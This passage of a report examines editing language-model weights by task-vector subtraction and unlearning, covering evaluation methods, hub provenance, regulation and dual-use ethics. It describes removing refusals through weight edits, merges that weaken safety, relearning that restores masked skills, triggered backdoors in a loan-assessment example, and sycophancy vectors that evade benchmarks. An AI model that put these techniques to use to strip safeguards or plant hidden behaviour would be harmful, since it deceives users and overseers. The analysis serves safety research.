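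Two shortcuts in the earlier tests did most to inflate the scores. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester replaces each wrong word with the right one before the model predicts the next. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model begins with another name. The tester supplies "Horacio", and the model may then get "Coppola" right and earn half the marks. The second shortcut cuts off the model's answer at the length of the right one, which hides any later mistakes. GRACE, a method that adds a memory module to the model, scored 98.3% in the old style of test and 1.2% in the realistic one, mainly because the edited model gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

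Teacher forcing also distorts measurements of side effects. In the study by Liu and colleagues, unedited Llama-3 scored 40.6% on questions whose answers it knew and 37.6% on questions whose answers it didn't know, so the score hardly reflected knowledge. Similarly, in the robot audit, an edit that wrecked the robot's other skills raised the teacher-forced error less than an edit that spared them. Later work has begun to adjust, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats answers the model generates on its own as a core measure.

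Editing many facts in sequence is harder still. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that most methods preserved general ability for fewer than 20 edits. After 10,000 edits, the models produced only empty or random text.

Li and colleagues also concluded that a few dozen edits can make a model less safe, even after safety training. Their evidence is limited because they measured safety with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a test of whether the model could recognise hateful text, neither of which tests whether it refuses harmful requests. Many of the safety scores also improved at 100 edits, and the researchers suspect this was because the edits had disrupted the model's knowledge. Evaluations should therefore report a model's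 ability alongside its safety scores, since a safety score is hard to interpret if it rises as the model breaks.

### Testing a safety claim

Ordinary requests measure tendency. To measure capability, the evaluator has to make the model try, for instance by putting worked examples in the prompt.

The answer format also matters. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice tests often overstate success and miss damage to the model's free-form writing. Such tests can also understate success. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an optimised prompt that seemed to restore nearly all of a model's forgotten knowledge when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters. The prompt helped much less when the model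 had to write out the answer.

Any claim about safety also needs an adaptive test, since chat models with similar scores on fixed requests can differ greatly once a tester adjusts the requests. But a strong attack can supply information that the model lacked. Feng and colleagues considered an earlier attack that placed 100 optimised tokens before each question and reached nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions. Storing that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The prompt therefore had room for them, but it is unlikely to have contained them all, because the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions. However, when Feng and colleagues optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised the test, the same prompt raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

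Relearning tests can teach the model in the same way. Feng and colleagues trained the language model Phi-1.5 on some questions from TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. It then answered questions about other invented authors more accurately, though it had never seen anything about them. The questions evidently shared patterns that helped the model guess. This is another reason to give the same training to a model that never had the target.

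The evaluator should retrain the edited model on the forgotten material in one test and on unrelated material in another. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and similar methods better resisted retraining on the forgotten material, while RMU and similar methods better resisted retraining on unrelated material. In the Zephyr-7B experiments described earlier, however, unrelated training undid much more of RMU's effect than NPO's. The ranking may depend on the model, so neither test can replace the other.

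### How many trials are enough

Zero successes in 20 trials looks like complete removal, but a skill that truly succeeds 16% of the time would still fail 20 times in a row in about 3% of such experiments. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of true rates compatible with a result, runs from 0% to 16% here. After n trials without a success, its upper end is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

A simpler rule sets the upper limit at about 3/n, the success rate at which n trials in a row would all fail only 5% of the time. Bounding the rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a success, or about 380 under the stricter Wilson formula. Even at a 1% rate, a service that receives 10,000 such requests would give 100 harmful answers.

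These calculations assume independent trials, so 300 rewordings of one question are much less informative than 300 different questions. The limit also applies only to the kinds of request in the sample, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

When two models are given the same requests, counting only the requests on which they differ can make the comparison more precise. Suppose an edited model refuses ten requests that the original answered, and answers two that the original refused. If the edit had no real effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Ma and colleagues used this method, McNemar's test, to compare static and adaptive results for the same requests. They did not correct for making 21 comparisons, about one of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real differences.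 Their main results passed a stricter threshold of 1%.

### Checking the judges

People can't read every answer in a large test, so automated judges usually score them. Ma and colleagues checked their two judges by labelling 100 answers by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.78 |
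| Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 |
| Harmful only if both agree | 0.66 |

The combined rule matched the human labels on 84% of the answers. Chance alone would have produced about 53%, so kappa is (84 − 53)/(100 − 53), or 0.66.

Llama Guard flagged too many answers as harmful, and its rates were 10 to 40 points higher than those of the combined rule, which counts an answer as harmful only if both judges flag it. The combined rule removes many false alarms, but it also misses harmful answers that only one judge caught. These misses are the more serious error when claiming that a model is safe. An evaluator can show the range by also reporting how many answers at least one judge flagged.

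In this sample, the HarmBench classifier alone agreed with people better than the pair did. The second judge was still useful for checking whether the conclusions depended on a single program, and Ma and colleagues got the same ranking of models from the HarmBench classifier alone. The human sample should include both answers that the judges passed and answers they flagged. It should also include answers from the edited model, because an edit can change a model's style in ways that cause a judge to make errors. Ma and colleagues inspected answers and traced the apparent safety gain from adding mathematics mostly to a scoring error.

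Scores computed without a judge also need checking. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) tests 12 measures of unlearning on models trained with or without the relevant knowledge, to see whether each measure scores the two groups differently.

### The minimum report

Wang and colleagues propose that anyone reporting an edit should give at least:

- the number of successes and trials for the target and for every control
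- the mean and worst control results, as shares of the unedited model's performance
- which data they used to choose the edit and which to evaluate it
- what data and training the removal required.

They also advise excluding edits that failed to suppress their target from any locality average. An edit that does nothing preserves every control, so including it would reward failure. For a chat model, the report should also include the judges' error rates and the number of attempts the adaptive tester had.

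### Subtraction in unlearning benchmarks

Standard benchmarks would make it easier to compare subtraction with other methods, but few include it. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested it alongside seven other methods on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how closely the models reproduced the original wording and how well they answered questions about the content. The goal is to match a model retrained without those texts.

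| | News: wording | News: facts | Books: wording | Books: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 99.7 | 52.4 |
| Retrained without the material | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |

Subtraction removed almost nothing, although the paper's introduction describes it as especially effective. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues repeated the test in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), and it also failed on both datasets. In their run, the score for reproducing news articles rose from 56.3 to 66.7.

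Shi and colleagues tried subtraction at only one strength, λ = 1, so their results don't rule out that it can remove memorised text. The vector for the books may also have been poor, since the model could already recite them almost perfectly and further training had little to add.

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that plain subtraction on TOFU removed the model's knowledge of the target authors, but also too much of its knowledge of the authors it was supposed to remember. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether unlearning spares knowledge shared with other documents, includes both plain subtraction and a version that applies gradient ascent first.

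Critics have found faults in the benchmarks. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that MUSE tests only a very small part of the large collection of sentences a model is supposed to forget. Both MUSE and TOFU first fine-tune a model on the material it will later forget, and Fan and colleagues found that this step alone substantially reduces the model's ability to follow instructions. Some of the damage an evaluator sees after unlearning may therefore come from the fine-tuning.

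Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made a Llama 3 model forget the authors in the English TOFU questions by removing a task's directions from its weights. They also tested it on translations of the questions. The model passed the forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed in ordinary Hindi script. A model passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference between its answers and a retrained model's, so passing is easier when there are few questions. Lizzo and Heck recommend testing with the original questions first, then with paraphrases and translations, and finally by trying to recover the information.

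### An invented example

The following edit and all its numbers are invented. A developer wants to publish the weights of a chat model that cannot write phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. The plan is to fine-tune a copy on phishing emails and subtract the task vector. The developer sets three conditions in advance:

- The edited model writes phishing emails for no more than about 1% of direct requests.
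- Every control keeps at least 90% of its original score.
- After brief retraining, the edited model is no better at phishing than a model that never learned the skill.

On a set of 100 requests, λ = 0.6 is the lowest value that stops all phishing emails. Performance on the control tasks holds steady up to 0.8 and then drops sharply on all of them, so 0.6 is within the selective range. The developer then runs 300 new trials for each task. Two judges score the answers, and a person who reads 100 of them finds few mistakes.

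| Successes in 300 trials | Unedited | Random vector | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing phishing emails | 276 | 273 | 0 |
| Writing business emails | 282 | 279 | 276 |
| Recognising phishing emails | 270 | 267 | 246 |
| School arithmetic | 234 | 231 | 231 |

The result on the target task puts the true rate below about 1%. On the control tasks, the edited model keeps 96% of its original performance on average and 91% at worst, so the edit meets the first two conditions. In an adaptive test, the tester can reword each of 100 requests up to ten times. The edited model writes a phishing email for 4 of the 100 requests, compared with 97 for the unedited model.

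The edit fails the relearning test. After training on 50 phishing emails, the edited model succeeds in 255 of 300 trials. A comparison model, trained from the start without phishing emails, succeeds in only 36 after the same training. The edit therefore hid the skill without erasing it, and anyone who downloaded the published weights could restore it with 50 examples.

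## Edited models in circulation and the rules that apply to them

Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, hosted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*) and about 2.9 million by July (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). No reliable figure exists for how many of these models contain edits made by weight arithmetic, because outsiders rely mostly on what uploaders choose to write about their models.

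### How common merged models are

An uploader can name a new model's parent and state whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small file of weight changes, usually in LoRA form) or a quantised copy, which stores the same weights less precisely. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, collected these declarations for small language models in January 2026. The table shows the four models with the most fine-tunes.

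| Parent model | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantised copies | Merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 845 | 617 | 230 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 608 | 173 | 235 | 14 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 362 | 47 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 234 | 10 | 26 | 2 |

Merges make up 51 of the 3,458 derivatives, or 1.5%. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and also found that merges were much rarer than other derivatives. Ma and colleagues put the number of merges on public hubs in the tens of thousands without giving a count. That is plausible, since 1.5% of 2.9 million is about 43,000, but people may merge larger models more often than these small ones.

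Declared merges are also a poor measure of weight arithmetic. The platform has no category for subtraction, so an uploader has to list a model with a subtracted vector under a different category. For example, Han and Takahashi examined a version of Llama-3.2-1B that is listed as a fine-tune, although its maker removed its refusals by editing the weights directly.

Edited models can serve as the base for further models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two steps removed from the original. Someone who downloads such a model may inherit an edit that its uploader didn't know about. The number of derivatives is also growing quickly. Hugging Face's 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 new ones a day in the first seven months of the year.

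### What the models' pages disclose

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, according to a 2025 measurement that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models from January 2025 and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were blank.

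Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models have a model card, a page describing what the model is for and how its makers built it. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". An earlier study of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data and 18% gave information about bias.

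Information about safety is rarer still. Han and Takahashi gathered 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the four small models, filtered their cards by keyword, and had a language model judge those that remained. They found that 147 cards, or 5.5% of the total, documented a safety-related intention or measure. This figure is generous, because a card can count if it announces that the model's refusals have been removed. The search did not cover merges, so there is no comparable figure for them.

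A safety note is also weak evidence of how a model behaves. Han and Takahashi compared Meta's official chat version of Llama-3.2-1B with the pre-trained model and seven public derivatives. One derivative was trained on a content-safety dataset and documented as such, yet it scored 14 points worse than the chat version on resisting harmful requests and 30 points worse on refusing to help with cyberattacks. Another had no safety note but scored 6 points better on the first measure and 12 points better on the second. Eight models are too few to establish a pattern, but these two show that a buyer can't rely on the model card to judge safety.

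### Merging by the developers themselves

Large developers merge weights as well. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language model development, and Gladia Research Group's *Model Merging* gives two examples. ByteDance found it effective to average copies of a model saved at different points in one pre-training run. Cohere's 2025 technical report on its Command A model also supported merging. Cohere fine-tuned separate copies for different purposes, including safety, and merged them while developing the released model.

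Cohere also reported safety tests of the finished model, which should be tested because the earlier experiments showed that merging can weaken refusals. A developer in Cohere's position has made all the components from a common starting point, knows what data went into each, and can retrain one that causes problems. A hobbyist combining adapters from a public hub may have only their names and a few lines of description.

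### Removing a skill by filtering the data

A developer that trains its own model can try to keep a dangerous skill out instead of subtracting it later. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

Subtraction is applied to a model that already has the skill, and the subtracted vector can be added back. Filtering the training data keeps the model from learning whatever it would have learned only from the removed material, so the weights contain no suppressed version of it and there is no "cyberattack vector" to restore. This is why Lee and colleagues used models trained on filtered data as their standard for real removal. Filtering also avoids the damage that subtraction does to other skills by changing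 shared weights, although those skills may still suffer if they depended on the filtered material.

Filtering costs much more, because the developer has to decide what to remove before training and must repeat the training to change that decision. The score of 81% is still high, presumably because the model learned most of what the test requires from material that Moonshot kept, such as ordinary programming and descriptions of how software fails. Removing more of the hacking skill would mean removing more of the material that teaches useful programming, and the same overlap makes subtraction difficult. The two scores also don't show how quickly further training would restore the missing 9.5 points. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone with suitable data can try.

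### What hubs do not check

Anyone can download a model from a hub, change it, and upload the result, claiming it is better at some task. In *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that neither the platforms nor any third party verifies that the claimed training produced the uploaded weights. An uploader can also give an altered model a name close to the original's. The paper is about methods for editing single facts, but models edited with task vectors also go unverified.

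Youssef and colleagues argue that such edits are especially attractive to attackers because they require little computation, are precise and are hard to notice. The claim about computation is well supported. The claim about precision rests largely on older tests, and fact editing did much worse in the realistic tests described earlier. However, an attacker may not need a high success rate if a few altered answers are enough.

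Honest mistakes are probably more common than attacks. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly chosen public adapters was made for exactly the model being tested and whether it changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only six passed both of these basic checks. Many of the others may work properly on a different model, so the result measures how easily a user could pick the wrong adapter, not how many are broken.

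In one such mismatch, an adapter offered for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3, as its configuration file recorded. When Aharon and colleagues merged it with other adapters at full strength, the model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 21.7 percentage points. With a properly matched adapter, it fell by 9.2 points. A user who saw only the first result might have blamed the merging method.

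These checks cover origin and size, so an adapter can pass both and still contain a backdoor. Researchers have also found that a component can pass safety checks on its own but cause harm after merging. The merged model therefore needs its own tests, regardless of what is known about its components.

### Tracing where a model came from

The simplest protection is a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. Aharon and colleagues published hashes for the adapters they used so that others can confirm they have the same files. A hash can show that a file has changed since someone tested it, but not what changed or whether the change matters.

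Ajibode and colleagues try to fill in missing descriptions automatically. Their program uses a model's tags and its configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers, to predict its licence and how its maker derived it. For 167,089 models with missing entries, it increased the number of traceable chains of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains. These are predictions, though, and subtraction can leave the configuration file unchanged, so an undisclosed edit of that kind has to be found in the weights.

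Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares the weights themselves. It reads 100–300 megabytes from fixed positions in a model and compares this sample with those of known models. A full download of a 7-billion-weight model would be about 15 gigabytes. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, the tool ranked the right parent first every time. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are good, but the test was small. The tool is designed to be cautious because a false accusation of copying can do serious harm.

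In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of the two models. Huawei denied the accusation. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the same measure, and modelDNA prints that range beside every result because the score is hard to interpret without it.

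The tool can also recover the recipe of a merge. Most merging methods produce approximately a weighted sum of the models involved, and the same is then true of samples taken from the same positions. If y is the sample from the merged model, x₀ the sample from the shared starting model and xᵢ the samples from the fine-tuned models, the tool looks for the numbers αᵢ that best fit

y − x₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

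Each difference in brackets is a sampled task vector, so αᵢ is its scaling coefficient. The three-weight model from the beginning started at (1.0, −0.5, 2.0) and had the task vector (0.4, 0, −0.3). If an investigator finds a model with the weights (0.8, −0.5, 2.15), subtracting the starting weights gives (−0.2, 0, 0.15). This is −0.5 times the task vector, so someone subtracted half of the task vector from the starting model.

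On a real merge of three models with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But it did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the task vectors were very similar and the merging method had added enough random variation to make the evidence ambiguous.

The calculation works only if the investigator has the right candidate models. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the fit gave a weight of 0.44 to one of its grandparents, which reflected the model's ancestry rather than its recipe. This is a serious limitation for subtraction, because a person who makes a toxic copy to obtain a vector has no reason to publish it. Edits calculated from a model's activations don't involve such a copy.

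If the original model is known and available, an investigator can still subtract its weights from those of the suspect model to obtain the whole edit. An edit to a single fact may stand out, since some methods change only one matrix. The edit is much harder to spot if the uploader also fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes most of the weights slightly. A quick scan can also miss small edits. The tool classified one genuine fine-tune as a quantised copy because its weights had changed so little.

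An evaluator could not tell what an edit does even from a complete record of the changed weights, and overlap with known safety directions is, as noted earlier, an unreliable warning sign. The evaluator can use tracing to identify which model to compare against, but then has to test the behaviour.

### When someone who edits a model becomes its provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

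When other people modify these models, the Act's recitals limit their duties to the modification. For example, a modifier might add a description of the new training data to the existing documentation. The Act itself does not specify how large a change must be for the modifier to count as a provider.

The European Commission said in guidelines published in July 2025 that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

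Weight arithmetic falls far below any of these thresholds. Suppose a company trained a model with 8 billion weights using 9 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 3 × 10²³. Subtracting a scaled task vector takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight, or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations. The fine-tuning that produced the vector takes more. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, training on 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, but the threshold is still about 600,000 times higher.

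So a person who removes a model's refusals by subtraction would not normally become its provider under this test, though the edit may change the model's risks more than a large amount of harmless training would. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it has some room to consider an edit's effect instead. But a modifier who reads the guidelines would reasonably conclude that the duties do not apply.

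The Act has a different rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention computation, so a one-second subtraction could qualify. After a postponement in 2026, these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. They cover only systems put to the listed uses, not a chat model that is simply hosted on a hub.

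### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material modifications. Most duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting that of their affiliates.

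The law therefore doesn't cover an outsider's edit that takes little compute, even if the original model is above the threshold. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using that amount of computation, which someone who only downloads the weights and subtracts a vector has not done. Revenue alone doesn't change this, so a bank with billions in revenue that edits an open model is also outside the law.

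Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law sets no compute threshold for "substantially", so a developer that edits the weights of its own released model could have to publish a new report if the edit changes the model's behaviour enough.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Like California's law, it applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so neither law covers the people most likely to publish a model edited at low cost. Large developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

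The case for computation thresholds is that developers can estimate their computation before training begins, and regulators can concentrate on a few companies without burdening thousands of hobbyists. However, while computation is a reasonable guide to how capable a new model will be, it very poorly predicts how much an edit will change an existing one.

### Licences and liability

Someone below every threshold may still be bound by the original model's licence. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for instance, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. But Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of 320,065 derivative models had a different licence from their parent model. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which prohibits those uses. A later user may then break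 the original terms without having seen them.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, a modification qualifies if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company that sold an edited model could therefore be liable for injuries it caused, even if someone else trained the model and the edit took little computation. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes many of the edited models on public hubs.

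## Ethical arguments about removing and adding capabilities

Few legal duties apply to someone who edits an open model with little compute, so what that person ought to do is mostly an ethical question. People disagree about whether a model should have certain abilities and whether editing methods help those who want to cause harm. They also disagree about whether the fact that a base model is already public excuses what others make from it, and about who should decide what counts as a fault.

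### The case for removing an ability

When Ilharco and colleagues introduced subtraction, they gave two examples of abilities that a developer might remove for ethical or legal reasons: recognising faces and reading personal information in pictures. They did not set out the argument in full, but it needs three premises:

1. The ability lets a model's users harm people who never agreed to it, such as a stranger in a photograph.
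2. Those people can't protect themselves, because they don't know that anyone is using the model on them.
3. The developer can remove the ability without taking away much that other people need.

The first two premises are plausible for face recognition. The third is harder to defend because the same ability often does good as well. For example, a blind person may use an image model to read letters and medicine labels, which takes the same skill as reading a stranger's address on an envelope. Subtracting that skill to protect the stranger would also stop the blind person from using the model to read.

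A developer could instead keep the skill and train the model to refuse certain uses, such as copying details from identity documents. This is a good option for a model on a company's servers, but a poor one for downloadable weights, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. Subtraction also worked less well on faces than on text, although the case for removal is arguably stronger for faces.

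A developer who accepts the argument should test how the edit affects people who rely on the ability. If the edit fails and the danger is serious enough, the developer should also be willing to withhold the weights.

### Whether masking is enough

The stranger in the photograph is harmed only if someone uses the model to identify them. Masking the ability is enough to prevent that harm as long as nobody restores it. Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop others from trying, and brief retraining may bring the ability back, as it did with the robot's drawer skill.

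Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) survey unlearning in *SoK* and classify methods by whether developers intend them to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They argue that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, whereas data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. They count subtraction among the methods intended for removal, but describe a study in which attackers could recover forgotten data more easily after subtraction than after gradient ascent. They suggest this is because developers have to limit the size of the edit to protect the model's other abilities.

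Anyone who edits a model and only masks an ability should say so, because someone who reads that the ability has been "removed" may conclude that the weights are safe to publish.

### The right to have personal data erased

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent. The right can extend to models. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In the board's view, a model's weights can contain personal data even if nobody designed the model to reproduce that data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people can sometimes demand deletion from the language model itself.

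Retraining without the data is the surest way to comply, but it is unclear whether a person can insist on it. Graßhoff and colleagues report that some legal scholars think so, because only full retraining comes with a proven guarantee. The French data protection authority, CNIL, however, says an organisation may in principle reject the request because retraining costs so much. That reason is much weaker for a small model that is cheap to retrain.

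Masking a model's output with a filter probably doesn't count as erasure. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a filter leaves the data in the weights, while approximate unlearning suppresses the data's influence and can leave traces. They see little role for filters except as an emergency measure when every other option would be disproportionate.

Regulators have objected to a similar substitution outside AI. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports on a joint investigation by national authorities. According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, the board found that organisations anonymised personal data instead of permanently deleting it, often so weakly that someone could still identify the people concerned. Someone with the right technique can likewise recover a masked fact from a model's weights.

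The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sees a use for masking as a safeguard. In July 2026, it opened a consultation on its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the board admits developers can't currently make a model unlearn something easily. The board expects developers to use other controls when they may have collected sensitive data unintentionally, and IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* lists output filters among these controls. Developers can therefore have good reason to mask personal data, but they can't claim that masking has removed the data from the model.

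Subtraction is a particularly poor way to erase someone's data, because it removes what a set of examples has in common rather than one person's records. It could also expose the data. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that attackers who can query a model before and after unlearning can compare its answers, and they report that researchers have reconstructed deleted training data this way. If a developer has published the weights from before and after subtraction, the difference between them is the scaled task vector, which the developer made from the data the person wanted deleted.

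Editing a model to remove personal data does not change the copies and derivatives already made from it. An organisation that has shared personal data must tell the recipients about an erasure request, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But developers usually know only the companies they deal with directly. Graßhoff and colleagues call derivatives that nobody can properly trace "models in the dark", and each may hold another copy of the data.

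The organisation may also reply that it can't find the person in its model. CNIL's guidance suggests this is usually true currently, but Graßhoff and colleagues fear that a broad reading would let organisations escape most requests. At a minimum, an editor handling such a request should tell the person whether the edit erased the data or only suppressed them, and pass the request on to known recipients of the model.

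### Dual use

Anyone who can subtract a harmful trait from a model can also add it, because the two edits differ only in sign. If the edit is also easy to make, effective and hard to notice, publishing the method gives attackers a practical tool. People who publish such methods should therefore help prevent their misuse.

The first step is simple arithmetic, and the trait experiments confirmed it in practice. Youssef and colleagues make the most detailed case for the rest in their position paper, which is about editing single facts. The table compares the four properties that they think make fact editing attractive to attackers with the corresponding properties of task vectors.

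| Property | Fact editing | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Free software with example code | Much the same |
| Affordable | Often one example and a few seconds or minutes | Cheap to apply, but an ordinary vector first takes fine-tuning |
| Effective | 99.8% success in one older test | Strong for traits, but too broad for a single fact |
| Hard to notice | Other answers barely change | Benchmark scores may barely change, but everyday answers do |

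The argument about accessibility applies well here. Song and Zheng observe that toolkits such as MergeKit let people without deep expertise use advanced merging methods.

The computation needed for an edit depends on the method. Youssef and colleagues report that editing ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights took almost 170 seconds with MEMIT, and less than 7 seconds with a method that uses a separate, already trained editing network. An ordinary task vector takes more computation because it requires fine-tuning, which the training-free vectors of Perin and colleagues avoid.

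Stealth carries over least well from false facts to traits. A false fact appears only when someone asks about it, whereas a trait affects most conversations, so users would soon notice an evil chatbot. They might not notice a sycophantic one, because they could mistake flattery for politeness. When Perin and colleagues added their sycophancy vector to Llama, the trait score rose from 3.60 to 94.64, while the general-knowledge score hardly changed and the arithmetic score fell by less than three points.

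### Objections to the dual-use argument

Youssef and colleagues respond to three objections, one of which is that editing damages models too badly for attackers to use them. They reply that researchers have already fixed many of these failures. For fact editing, the objection is stronger than they allow, because the methods do poorly in realistic tests. For task vectors, its strength depends on the method, and an attacker needs only one that works. The training-free vector for evil did far less damage to Llama's arithmetic than the ordinary one.

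Another objection is that most people use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues answer that journalists and organisations concerned about privacy often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a commercial model. They worry most about people who never use the model directly, such as a journalist's readers, who can't tell where a false claim came from. The same reply applies to task vectors.

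Critics also say that editing creates no new kind of risk, because unedited models already show bias and spread misinformation. The reply is that an edit can be more targeted than these flaws, and so escape tests that look for broad patterns. This argument is strong for edits that insert a false fact but weak for edits that add a trait, because a trait is a broad pattern that a suitable test should find.

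Backdoors are an exception, because they have no effect until the trigger appears. Youssef and colleagues describe a fact-editing method that inserted a backdoor with 15 examples and two minutes of computation. In their example, a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and an attacker who includes the trigger is approved every time. Anyone could store such a change as a weight difference and add it to other copies of the same model.

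One objection they don't discuss is that an attacker often needs no edit, because a prompt can bring out the same behaviour, as it did in the trait experiments. But a prompt affects only the attacker's own conversations, while an edited model affects everyone who downloads it believing it is normal. The main danger is deception, so disclosing edits and having people other than the uploader test models would help more than keeping the method secret.

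Editors have some reason to limit what they release. If someone makes a toxic copy of a model to obtain a vector, that copy has few legitimate uses after the experiment, and its maker can describe the work without publishing it. Withholding a training-free vector protects less, because anyone with the prompts and the model can recalculate it. Perin and colleagues also warn that well-meant edits can weaken a model's safeguards, so editors need to test for this.

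### If the base model is already public

Hu and colleagues found that merging chat models with their base models removed much of the chat models' resistance to toxic prompts. They argue that this adds no new risk for the community, because anyone can already download the base model and a merged model is at least as safe. They call the base model the "safety floor".

Some of their own merges scored slightly below this floor. The more serious problem is that a safety score doesn't measure how useful a model is to someone with bad intentions. Gemma's base model followed instructions poorly. The merge closest to the chat model followed them almost as well as the chat model, but was much less safe. An abusive user might well prefer that merge to either model it came from.

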